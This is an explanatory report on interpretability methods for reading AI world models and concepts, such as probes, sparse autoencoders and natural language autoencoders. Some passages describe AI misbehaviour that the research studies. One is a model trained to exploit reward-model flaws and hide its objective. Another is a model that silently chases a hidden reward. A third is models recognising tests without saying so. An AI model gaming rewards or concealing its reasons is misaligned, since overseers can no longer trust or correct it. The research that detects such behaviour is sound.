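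An agent with a failure rate of 10% on goals of up to 101 steps must encode a probability of 50% to within about 7.5 percentage points. For an event with a probability of 1%, the bound is about 1.5 points, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent could get by without representing the event at all. The bound for that event falls to 0.1 points only when goals reach about 22,000 steps. The theorem therefore guarantees least about rare events, such as an uncommon side effect, which may matter a great deal to people.

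Richens and colleagues also prove that nobody can recover such a model from an agent that only pursues immediate results, because the agent can pick the best action for the next step without encoding any particular probabilities. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, a simplified method recovered the probabilities with low average error, even though the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't see the whole state and shows that less general agents also encode a model.

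The theorem shows that the agent contains information about the probabilities, but the agent may never use it to plan. For example, an enormous table with the best action for every goal would satisfy the theorem, because anyone could calculate the probabilities from the table. The agent also doesn't have to know which of two simultaneous events causes the other. It could know exactly how often fear and agreement occur together after a threat without representing that the fear produced the agreement.

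### Whose concepts does the recovered model use?

The recovered model describes changes between states, but whoever sets the goals has to choose those states. If people can only give a hospital's AI goals about signatures, its choices will reveal its estimates of how likely patients are to sign after different explanations. To learn what it predicts about patients' understanding, people need to give it goals about understanding and check that it achieves them. The method can't supply that concept, so people have to solve much of the translation problem before they can use the method to learn those predictions.

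Richens and colleagues note that a probe has a similar limitation, because the researcher has to assume a set of states in advance. Their method recovers the environment's true probabilities but does not directly show how the agent represents them. If the researcher instead assumes that the agent acts consistently with its own beliefs, the same method recovers those beliefs, but still only in terms of the chosen states.

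Asking a system questions has the same problem. Rothenfusser and Blando (2025), in *Vector Ontologies as an LLM world view extraction method*, asked the language model GPT-4o-mini to place 50 music genres on eight scales, including energy, danceability and tempo. They worded the request for each genre in 47 ways. The answers for a genre lay on average 0.16 from their centre, compared with 0.77 for random points, so the model was fairly consistent. They conclude that they extracted part of its internal world model. But they took the scales from the music service Spotify and instructed the model to use them. The result shows that GPT-4o-mini can describe music on those scales, but it might organise music quite differently when it isn't asked to use them.

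### Tests of larger language models

In their 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues also gave eight language models puzzles about who sits where. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had one definite answer. But when two sets of clues left exactly the same arrangements possible, it usually gave different answers for each set about which further clues were allowed. Its compression score was 0.21, and the other models scored between 0.08 and 0.53.

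Newer models do better on some tasks of this kind. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) examines mistakes in commentary on chess games. Open-weight models often put pieces on the wrong squares. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 mostly avoided this, but their descriptions of lines of play several moves ahead became inconsistent with the board. Tools that checked positions and legal moves removed most of the basic errors, leaving mainly mistakes about tactics. This suggests that part of an AI's effective world model can be in a program it consults, where someone who studied only the network's activations would miss it.

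In *World Agent*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on keeping a simulated world running, which required turning story events into correct changes to the world and carrying their consequences forward. Scores fell steadily as the researchers removed ready-made structure from the world, and every model was worst at checking causal relations. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) reports that language models lost track of the state in a planning task, whereas an agent with an explicit model was more stable. It warns against generalizing from this single controlled case to language models as a whole.

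All of these studies judge models by their output, so they can't easily distinguish a missing world model from one that the system has but fails to update or consult. In the chess case, a researcher could decode the board after each imagined move. If the decoded board were right and the commentary wrong, the problem would be in how the model used that board.

### From present systems to future ones

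The theorem is the safest basis for inferences about future systems because it doesn't depend on how they work. If an agent reliably achieves long and varied goals in an environment that fits the assumptions, its behaviour must encode how that environment responds. In general, the more capable the agent is, the more accurate the encoded model has to be. The incoherent maps found in the models of 2024 don't show that highly capable agents can do without this information.

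It is much less certain whether people will recognise the concepts in such a model, especially if the agent learns mainly from its own actions rather than from human text. Even in Othello-GPT, where researchers knew which of three states every square was in, the network's variables weren't the ones they first looked for. When an AI knows more than people do, they may not know the true state to compare with its activations.

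Findings about one system's shortcuts don't automatically apply to another system either. The street-map and Othello results both suggest that broad training makes world models more complete, but those were small worlds with fixed rules. A future system might train on far more varied situations and learn a more coherent model of patients' understanding. It might also learn a better shortcut that fails only in cases its training never included.

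Builders can reuse the tests more easily than the results. To check whether an AI treats two histories as leading to the same state, people must be able to recognise that the two states are the same in the respect they care about, but they don't have to understand everything the AI knows. For example, they can tell that two patients both understand the risks of an operation if each has explained them correctly in their own words. But if the AI predicts that only one patient will regret the operation, people can't tell from this test whether the AI is wrong or has noticed a difference they missed.

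## Locating a chosen concept inside the model

A hospital's AI may represent whether somebody has pressured a patient, but its builders can't use that information until they know where in the model to find it. They have their reference cases and can record every activation, but they still need a function of those activations that gives high scores to coerced patients and low scores to everyone else.

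### From reference cases to a score

A language model reads text in pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes an activation for every token at every layer. A patient record of 300 tokens in a model with 28 layers produces 8,400 activations, each with thousands of numbers. The usual procedure reduces these to a single score for the record:

1. Run every reference case through the model, in the format the system will receive in use.
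2. Record the activations at several layers and token positions.
3. For each combination of layer and position, fit a direction on some of the cases.
4. Keep the combination that works best on a second set of cases.
5. Set a threshold on the score, and measure the errors on a third set.

The position matters because in most language models a token's activation depends only on that token and the text before it. If the record mentions the employer's threat after the word "agrees", the activation at "agrees" can't reflect the threat. The last token's activation can reflect the whole record, so researchers often use it, although by then the model is also computing its reply.

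*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) applies a very simple version of this procedure to Google's Gemma 3 27B. For each of 500 concepts, the researchers gave the model the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the concept's name, took the activation at the last token of layer 37, and subtracted the average activation for 100 unrelated nouns. The result for each concept is a direction in a space of 5,376 dimensions. The average cosine similarity between two concepts was only 0.03, but the standard deviation was 0.28, about twenty times what random directions in that space would give. Many of these directions therefore overlap, so a score for one concept will partly reflect others.

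When a concept's boundary matters, its name is a poor substitute for reference cases. The prompt "Tell me about coercion" may produce a direction for the topic of coercion. A patient's question about the hospital's coercion policy would then also score high on that direction, even if nobody had coerced the patient.

### The difference of means

*Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) sets out several ways of fitting a direction in the same notation. The simplest subtracts the average activation of the cases without the concept, μ₀, from the average of those with it, μ₁:

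d = μ₁ − μ₀

A new activation a gets the score d · a. With equally common classes, a natural threshold is the score of the point halfway between the two averages:

t = d · (μ₁ + μ₀) / 2

Suppose a network has two numbers per activation. The first increases with the strength of coercion and the second with the formality of the text. The builders took their coerced cases from court judgments and their other cases from chat messages, so the average activations are (3, 2) for the coerced cases and (1, 0) for the others. The direction is the difference between these averages, (2, 2), and the halfway point is (2, 1). The threshold is the dot product of the direction and the halfway point, 2 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 6.

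A formal letter about a patient who chose freely has the activation (1, 4). Its score is 2 × 1 + 2 × 4 = 10, mostly from formality, so the builders' detector wrongly flags it.

If the builders balance the two classes to be equally formal, the averages might be (3, 1) and (1, 1). The direction is then (2, 0) and the threshold is 4. The same letter now scores 2, and the detector correctly lets it through, even though the model hasn't changed. Matched pairs provide this balance automatically.

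### The linear probe

The difference of means ignores how widely the cases vary around their averages. A linear probe can take this into account. The standard kind, logistic regression, estimates the probability that a case has the concept:

p(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · a + b)))

Training chooses the weights w and the constant b to minimise

−Σ [yᵢ log p(aᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − p(aᵢ))] + λ‖w‖²

where yᵢ is 1 if case i has the concept and 0 otherwise. The first part penalises confident mistakes and the second keeps the weights small. The vector w is the concept direction.

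In the unbalanced example, suppose formality has a variance of 4 within each class and coercion has a variance of 1. If both classes have the same bell-shaped spread and there are plenty of cases, logistic regression will find a direction proportional to the difference of means with each entry divided by its variance. That gives (2, 0.5) instead of (2, 2). The formal letter now scores 4, just below the new threshold of 4.5, so the probe classifies it correctly. The probe still gives formality some weight because formality helps to predict the label in these cases.

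The penalty on the weights is necessary because an activation often contains more numbers than there are reference cases. With 400 cases and 3,584 numbers, some direction will almost always separate the classes perfectly, even if the labels are random. Success on the training cases is therefore very little evidence that the direction represents the concept. Builders also have to keep both halves of a matched pair in the same set, or a case in the third set may be nearly identical to one used for training.

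The threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If missing a coerced patient is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the system should flag every patient whose probability of coercion is above 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If coercion is rarer among real patients than among the reference cases, the builders also have to correct the probabilities. For example, if it occurs in half the reference cases but only 5% of real ones, they should multiply the odds by 0.05/0.95, which turns a probability of 90% into about 32%.

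### Recursive feature machines

A concept may not increase steadily along any one direction. Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues addressed this in *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025), which *Science* published in February 2026. They used an algorithm called a recursive feature machine, which fits a nonlinear predictor and then extracts a direction from it.

The algorithm starts with kernel ridge regression, which predicts a case's label from the labels of similar cases. Wynn and colleagues used much the same formula to predict moral ratings. Here the measure of similarity depends on a matrix M, which sets how much each number in the activation counts. At first all the numbers count equally. After fitting a predictor f, the algorithm works out how steeply f changes in each direction at every training case, and updates the matrix:

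M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(aᵢ) ∇f(aᵢ)ᵀ

Here ∇f(aᵢ) is the list of slopes at case i. Numbers with steep slopes count more in the next round. After a few rounds, the researchers take M's top eigenvector, the direction along which M is largest, as the concept direction.

In the two-number example, suppose the slopes at three cases are (2, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 1). The entry of M for coercion is (4 + 16 + 0)/3, or about 6.7, and the entry for formality is about 0.3. In the next round, differences in coercion count twenty times as much, and the chosen direction is (1, 0). Because M squares the slopes, slopes of 2 and −2 add up instead of canceling as they would in an ordinary average. The algorithm can therefore detect that a number matters even if the concept rises and then falls as that number increases. Squaring also removes the sign, so the eigenvector doesn't show which direction means more of the concept,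 and researchers choose the sign that makes the scores correlate positively with the labels. If f is a straight-line predictor, its slopes are the same everywhere and the method returns the direction of an ordinary probe.

The *Science* study covered 512 concepts in five classes: fears, experts, moods, attachments to places, and personas. *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models*, from MIT News, gives examples such as a fear of buttons, a medievalist, and Ada Lovelace. The algorithm found a direction for "conspiracy theorist" by comparing the model's activations on 100 prompts related to conspiracies and 100 unrelated ones. When the researchers added this direction to the activations of a model that handles images and text, it answered a question about a famous photograph of the Earth as a conspiracy theorist would.

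According to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* (2026), finding a direction took fewer than 500 examples and less than a minute on one graphics processor. The method worked on models including Llama and DeepSeek, and in English, Chinese and Hindi. The researchers found newer and larger models easier to steer. They couldn't test closed models such as Claude, because the method requires access to the activations.

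They also used the directions to detect hallucinations and toxic text, and reported that this was more accurate than asking a model to judge the outputs. The advantage over ordinary probes can be small. On HaluEval, a test for hallucinations, the 2025 version of the paper gives 93.8% for the recursive feature machine and 93.5% for logistic regression.

### The choice of position can decide the result

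A follow-up study suggests that where researchers look matters at least as much as how they fit the direction. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, returned to the same 512 concepts in Llama 3.1 8B. Every prompt asks for thoughts on a general statement, such as "Life is what you make of it". Half the prompts begin with an instruction such as to personify someone who is afraid of marriage. All of them end with the same few tokens, which mark the start of the assistant's reply, and the researchers varied which of these tokens supplied the activation:

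| Concepts | Steered using the marker before the word "assistant" | Steered using the marker after it | Steered using a position chosen for each layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fears | 74.5% | 10.3% | 72.7% |
| Places | 76.7% | 20.0% | 77.9% |
| Personas | 46.4% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| Experts | 36.3% | 54.7% | 78.6% |
| Moods | 72.5% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Average | 61.3% | 49.3% | 78.2% |

The *Science* study had used the marker after "assistant". Moving two tokens back made most of the fears steerable, so someone who tried only the original position would have wrongly concluded that the model can't represent most of them. The results in the last column use the model's attention weights, which measure how much a token draws on each earlier token. At every layer, Davarmanesh and colleagues chose the token that drew most on the added instruction. They used the strength of that attention in place of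 yes-or-no labels, and steered only the layers where it was clearly above chance. With all three changes, the method steered about 95% of the concepts.

These figures measure steering, so they don't show how well the directions would detect a concept in ordinary text. The instruction also asks the model to play a role, so a direction found this way might represent acting frightened, while a hospital needs to recognise that a patient in a record is frightened.

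A direction can also detect a concept without being able to steer the model. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) scores how closely a concept's representation lines up with the model's outputs, and finds that this score predicts how far a difference of means can steer the model, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 across five models. The concept of which continent a place belongs to scored 0.70, and steering with it raised the probability of the target answer by 0.77. Concepts related to odd and even numbers scored below 0.05, and steering with them hardly changed the output. So a "coercion" direction could still be a good detector even if adding it has no effect on what an AI writes.

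### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

The methods above all require the builders to choose a concept first. Sparse autoencoders instead start from the activations alone and look for the concepts that the network itself uses. Researchers developed them mainly because of superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has numbers in its activations. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes a tiny network that had to represent 400 features with 30 neurons.

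An activation of just two numbers can represent five concepts if their directions are spaced evenly around a circle, 72° apart. If only "dog" is present, with strength 1, its own direction scores 1 and the two neighbouring directions score cos 72°, about 0.31. A cut-off of 0.5 then identifies the concept correctly. But suppose "apple" lies between "dog" and "heart", and a text mentions a dog and a heart, so the activation is the sum of their two directions. "Apple" scores 0.62 although there is no apple, while "dog" and "heart" score only 0.19 each. The arrangement works as long as few concepts are present at once. Real activations have thousands of numbers, which leaves much more room for separate directions, but the same interference can occur.

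A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this packing. It turns an activation a into a much longer list of features z, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list:

z = max(0, W_in a + b),  â = W_out z + c

Training minimises the rebuilding error plus a penalty on the features that are switched on:

‖a − â‖² + λ Σ zⱼ

Each column of W_out is a direction, which people interpret by looking at the texts that activate its feature most strongly. To find features for coercion, a builder would run the reference cases through the model and check which features activate on coerced patients but not on the near misses.

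The penalty can lead to a wrong answer. In the circle, the sum of "dog" and "heart" is 0.62 times the direction of "apple". An autoencoder that has learned all five directions can explain the activation with two features at strength 1, or with "apple" alone at 0.62. Training favors "apple" because it gives a smaller penalty. Such exact coincidences are less likely in larger spaces, but training still rewards short descriptions of activations rather than finding the concepts that people care about.

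### Do sparse autoencoders beat simpler methods?

In 2025, several groups tested ways to locate a chosen concept. Wu, Arora and colleagues built AxBench, a benchmark with 500 concepts and two sizes of Google's Gemma 2. The difference of means detected concepts with an average AUROC of about 0.94, compared with about 0.70 for autoencoders. For steering, judges scored the outputs on a scale from 0 to 2. Prompting the model to include the concept had an average score of about 0.89, compared with 0.24 for the difference of means and 0.17 for autoencoder features.

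Much of the autoencoder's shortfall in detection came from choosing the wrong features. For each concept, AxBench used the feature whose automatic label matched it, and those labels are often inaccurate. Selecting the feature with labelled examples instead raised the AUROC to about 0.92, which was still no better than the method that uses a single subtraction.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* whether autoencoder features add anything to a researcher's existing tools. They trained probes on 113 classification tasks, including versions with few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels or a distribution shift. Probes on autoencoder features sometimes beat ordinary methods on individual tasks. But adding these probes to the ordinary methods did not improve overall performance when a researcher used validation data to choose the best method for each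 task.

A team at Google DeepMind studied how to detect harmful requests, a task closer to the hospital's. The requests included disguised ones of a kind absent from the training data. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect even on these. Probes limited to a few autoencoder features could fit the training data but did clearly worse on the disguised requests. Training the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team reduced its work on sparse autoencoders as a result.

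Arad, Mueller and Belinkov defend steering with features, arguing that AxBench chose its features badly. A feature that responds when a concept appears in the input often has little effect on the output, and removing such features made steering two to three times better in their tests. *The Eiffel Tower Llama* adds that the useful range of steering strengths is narrow, around half the size of a typical activation. It also found that holding a feature at a fixed value worked better than adding to it, contrary to AxBench's result for Gemma.

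Peng, Movva and colleagues give the other reply in the title of their paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. This seems right. A probe needs labels to train on, but with good labels for coercion it can use everything in the activation, including whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

Autoencoder features can also help people understand a probe. *Making Linear Probes Interpretable* trains a probe on about 16,000 features with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. In its example, 82 features kept nonzero weights, and the probe classified 88.5% of validation cases correctly. A builder could read the 82 descriptions and notice that several are about legal language, a dependence on formality that is very hard to see in a list of 3,584 weights.

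### Are single neurons readable after all?

Sparse autoencoders would be less necessary if people could interpret the network's own neurons. Here, a neuron is a unit inside one of a model's layers that computes a single number, which the layer then uses to update the activation. A neuron that responds to several unrelated concepts is polysemantic. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* treats superposition as one possible explanation of polysemanticity, so evidence that superposition doesn't explain a particular polysemantic neuron doesn't rule it out elsewhere.

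In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that he and other researchers had misread the evidence. The best-known polysemantic neuron, in an early image model, responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and he now thinks it detects V shapes. He attributes most other apparent mixtures to "recursive generalisation", in which a neuron gradually extends to related cases during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then extended to "diy" and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

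Cammarata reports a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an Alibaba model, that counts each neuron's strongly positive and strongly negative responses separately. Roughly 90% of these had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and between 2% and 4% remained unexplained. He warns that the figures depend on how many weak responses are included and on what counts as one thing.

Comparing Cammarata's 90% with the 1.7% that he and others reported in 2023 would be misleading. The earlier figure came from GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model with about 307,000 neurons, and counted the 5,203 neurons for which a short explanation captured more than half of the variation in the neuron's responses. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model. So most of the increase comes from better tools and a different standard,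 and the newer model accounts for at most the rest. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, also rejects the direct comparison, though he considers the work an important advance.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* quotes him calling the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He also doubts that explaining neurons one at a time can guarantee a complete picture, since a neuron with a harmless meaning could contribute to something dangerous when combined with others.

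A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), provides firmer measurements from a newer Qwen model. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's specialised sub-networks on each pass raised its prediction error by only 2.9%, so it is reasonable to concentrate on strong responses. AI agents also wrote a description of each neuron, and a second model used it to predict whether the neuron would respond to a passage. These predictions were right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.

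However, comparing against random text makes the test easy to pass. A neuron described as responding to threats against workers would pass even if it also responded to ordinary discussions of sick pay, because hardly any random passages are about either. A neuron for consent would have to distinguish coerced patients from the near misses. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, but they find that a neuron's strong responses usually serve a few functions that people can describe.

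If this holds up, builders could look for "coercion" by checking which neurons respond to their reference cases. They might find separate neurons for threats, dependence and embarrassment. Cammarata similarly expects "deception" to be a useful starting label for several smaller mechanisms. A probe that adds those mechanisms together could still be a good detector, but the individual neurons would show what it detects.

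### How models represent value-laden concepts

Much of the recent evidence concerns harm, refusal, emotion and character traits. It shows that models separate these concepts well, but sometimes divide them differently from how people first did.

Harm and refusal are the clearest case of two concepts that can be mistaken for each other inside a model. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a different direction for each, so the refusal direction that researchers had already identified should not be treated as the model's concept of harm. Harmfulness was easiest to read at the last token of the user's request, and refusal at the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that introduce the reply. Moving the model's representation of a harmless request along the harmfulness direction made the model judge the request harmful, while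 moving it along the refusal direction made the model refuse without changing that judgement much. Some ways of getting round a model's safeguards lowered the refusal signal while the model still represented the request as harmful.

A hospital that wants to know whether an AI represents a plan as harmful should therefore not train a probe on requests labeled by whether the model refused or accepted them. Models also refuse requests for reasons other than harm, and they sometimes comply with requests they represent as harmful. Even a probe that classified those examples perfectly would detect whether the model is about to refuse.

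With emotions, it can be unclear whose state a direction describes. Anthropic extracted directions for 171 emotions from Claude Sonnet 4.5. *I used this repo to partially replicate Anthropic's emotion* reports broadly similar results for Llama 3.3 70B. But at the position where the assistant's reply begins, the correlation between the model's emotion scores and the user's emotion was 0.63 in Llama and only 0.11 in Sonnet. If a builder developed a "fear" reader on Llama and used the same position in Sonnet, it might miss a frightened patient. The reference cases need to include a calm person describing someone else's fear, and a frightened person whom the AI answers calmly.

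A similar method can locate character traits. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues extracted directions for evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate by comparing a model's replies when it was told to show the trait with its replies when it was told to avoid it. When they trained the models further, the shift along each direction correlated at 0.76 to 0.97 with the change in how strongly the models showed the trait. This is good evidence that the directions track something in the models' behaviour. It doesn't show that what the model treats as "evil" matches anyone's considered view, since another language model wrote the instructions and scored the replies.

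Many value-laden concepts come in degrees. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) uses linear probes and recursive feature machines to give sentences a continuous score for environmental, social and governance content. A continuous score suits pressure on a patient too, but the builders should check the middle of the scale against cases that people have ranked by severity. If a probe is trained only on extreme cases, its score may measure how likely it is that any pressure is present rather than how severe the pressure is.

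None of these results shows that a model has a single variable for consent. A probe that separates all the clear cases may combine the model's representations of threats, understanding and agreement, weighted however best fits the reference cases. If the builders train a separate probe for each part of consent, they can apply their own rule that every part must be present.

### Which method suits which situation

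| Situation | Method to try first | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| A few dozen matched pairs | Difference of means | Anything else that changes in every pair |
| Hundreds of varied, labelled cases | Linear probe | Features that happen to go with the label |
| Enough labels, but a linear probe does poorly | Recursive feature machine, after trying other positions and layers | A flexible predictor fits accidents of the data |
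| A suspicion that the probe relies on the wrong thing | Sparse autoencoder features or single neurons | Inaccurate descriptions |
| No labels, or no clear idea of the concept | Sparse autoencoder features or single neurons | The important concept is missing or divided |
| A need to change what the AI writes | Prompting, then steering along a direction | A good detector may steer badly |

For coercion, the builders already have labelled cases and matched pairs, so they should start with a difference of means for threats alone and try it at several layers and positions. A linear probe is more complicated, so there is little reason to prefer it unless it does better on the held-back cases. If both methods fail, the builders should not conclude that the model lacks the concept until they have checked that the activation comes after the text that mentions the threat. Autoencoder features or neurons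 are most useful once a detector works, because they can show whether it responds to the threat or to the language of court judgments.

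## Translating internal states into words

A probe detects only the concept its builders chose. A probe for threats can't show that an AI represents a patient as afraid of losing her visa, or that the AI treats her whole record as a training exercise. Several newer methods turn an activation into words, so people can read what it contains before deciding which concepts to look for.

### Asking questions about an activation

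An activation oracle is a language model that receives another model's activation and a question in plain English, such as whether the patient agreed willingly. One oracle can answer many questions, so researchers don't have to train a new probe for each concept.

To train an oracle, researchers need activations for which they already know the right answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an existing dataset. A user tells an assistant to include a paradox about quantum mechanics in its next reply, then asks for a thought-provoking idea. The oracle receives an activation from this conversation and learns to answer that the assistant engages the user with paradoxes.

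Researchers know that answer because the instruction is in the text. They lack answers for the activations they most want to understand, such as those of a model that is hiding something. The oracle therefore learns from a narrow set of easily checked facts and may not generalise to facts that nobody can check.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some oracles themselves on one narrow dataset. Simple rewordings of a question shifted the scores by up to 10%, and the oracles confidently invented answers. When asked about a model's reply to a query on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle gave an irrelevant explanation about how memorable a brand name was. An oracle can guess from the question itself, so if builders ask whether a patient was coerced, it can produce a plausible story about coercion without finding any in the activation.

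### An autoencoder that writes explanations

A natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, needs no question. Like a sparse autoencoder, it learns by rebuilding activations, but it rebuilds them from a few short paragraphs of text instead of a list of features. It has two parts, and both start as copies of the model under study:

- The verbaliser receives the activation in place of one token of its prompt and writes an explanation.
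- The reconstructor receives only the explanation and tries to reproduce the activation. It keeps the model's layers up to the one the activation came from and adds a linear step at the end.

If h is the activation, z the explanation and R(z) the reconstruction, training minimises

loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − loss / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

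where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always guessed h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. For example, if activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from h̄ and the reconstructions miss by 0.15, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

The verbaliser starts as a copy of the model, which has never received an activation in place of a token, so at first it writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore used a warm start. They cut texts off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at each point. They then trained the verbaliser to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. After the warm start, the reconstructions usually explained 30 to 40% of the variance in the activations.

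The next stage is reinforcement learning, which needs no descriptions from Opus. The verbaliser writes explanations, the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from each one, and training makes explanations that lead to small reconstruction errors more likely. The reconstructor learns from the same explanations by ordinary regression. A penalty limits how far the verbaliser drifts from readable text. By the end of training, the autoencoders for three Claude models explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

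The loss doesn't reward explanations for being true or useful. They still became more informative as training progressed, as measured by tests where the researchers knew what an activation should contain, although some of the gains were small. On one classification test, the score for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. Chalnev independently developed a very similar method that also combines a warm start with reinforcement learning.

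The method takes a lot of compute, because the verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for every activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to explain every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### Editing an explanation

If an explanation describes something the model uses, changing the explanation should let us change what the model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this with a rhyming couplet whose first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Opus 4.6 normally ends the second line with "rabbit". The explanation of the model's activation at the line break mentions a rabbit several times, before the model has written any of the second line.

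The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout this explanation, "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other:

Δ = R(edited explanation) − R(original explanation)

They then added Δ, scaled to a chosen strength, to the model's activation at the line break. The edit worked about half the time. With a strong enough edit, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but some lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently on Claude Haiku 3.5 at the layer where earlier research had located the planned rhyme.

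The edited text contains the word "mouse", so adding Δ might only make the model more likely to write that word. A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt indicated that even numbers earned a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steered the model with the difference, it gave odd numbers much more often. Steering in a random direction had less effect. This is better evidence that the explanation captured something the model used to choose its answer. But the setting is artificial, small changes to the prompt alter how often the model gives even numbers, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the behaviour through Anthropic's public interface.

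### Looking for a hidden objective

Anthropic also tested whether explanations help uncover a model's hidden objective. Researchers had trained a version of Haiku 3.5 to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score answers during training. Its training data included documents about a fictional study that listed 52 such flaws, including a preference for chocolate in recipes. The model learned to act on 47 of them and hide the reason. An AI auditor then had to find the common cause of the model's odd behaviour.

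According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors who had a natural language autoencoder but no access to the training data found the cause 12% to 15% of the time. Auditors without one succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

That is a clear improvement, but the auditors still failed at least 85% of the time. They also had advantages that other auditors may lack. The autoencoder had started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already held some knowledge of the fictional study. The choice of layer also mattered, since explanations from just before the model's midpoint mentioned reward models but those from two-thirds of the way through didn't. When auditors could search the documents from the model's first stage of training, the autoencoder didn't help them further.

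Anthropic also uses explanations to estimate how often a model represents a situation as a test without saying so. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, the explanations indicated this for 26% of problems. In ordinary conversations on Claude's website, the figure was below 1%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted a transcript if the explanation for any of 50 randomly chosen tokens referred to a test, so one false alarm per 1,000 explanations would be enough to flag about 5% of transcripts. The researchers therefore recommend using the percentages only to compare conditions. Such comparisons gave sensible results in all 11 evaluations they tried, with more realistic prompts either lowering the rate or leaving it the same.

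### False details and how to read around them

The explanations also contain false statements. One explanation for the carrot couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt.

To study such confabulations, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied the Opus 4.6 autoencoder to ordinary texts and had Claude Haiku 4.5 check its explanations against the texts. The rate of false claims, which they call substantial, stayed roughly flat during training. Claims about a text's theme were correct more often than claims about names, quotations or other details. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, an explanation could get the subject right but refer to a source the text never mentions.

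A false detail can still help the reconstructor. Naming the wrong Korean king, for instance, may produce an activation close to the right one, because both names suggest the same subject. The researchers tested this by deleting claims one at a time. Removing true claims damaged the reconstruction most, and removing false claims on a related subject did more damage than removing unrelated ones. These trends were too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

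The researchers follow these rules when they read explanations:

1. Look for themes and don't rely on individual details.
2. Give a claim more weight if it recurs in the explanations of several nearby tokens.
3. Check any claim about the input against the original text.
4. Confirm a finding with an independent method before trusting it.

The last rule proved useful when an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. References to Russian appeared in the explanations well before the model wrote any Russian, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They searched the data and found prompts that someone had translated into English and paired with untranslated replies.

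The first rule is a problem for consent because the near misses often share a theme. A patient whose employer threatens to fire her and a patient who asks about sick pay may both produce explanations about illness, work and worry. The explanations most often get details wrong, and the threat is a detail. So an explanation may help builders see that the AI connects a patient's decision with her job, but it is poor evidence that her employer threatened her. Claims about the model's own reasoning are even harder to judge, because the measurements covered only claims about the input.

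### Does a good reconstruction show what the words mean?

A verbaliser and a reconstructor could in principle develop a code that people can't read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for one by paraphrasing the verbaliser's explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Each change reduced the variance explained only slightly, so the reconstructor can't depend much on exact wording or order.

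A code that used ordinary words with shifted meanings would pass all of these tests. Suppose the verbaliser writes "coerced" whenever a patient is distressed, and the reconstructor learns to turn "coerced" back into distress, so the reconstruction is perfect. Changing "coerced" to "forced to agree", or to its French equivalent, makes little difference, because the reconstructor treats these phrases much alike. But anyone who reads the explanation will believe that somebody forced the patient to agree, even when nobody did.

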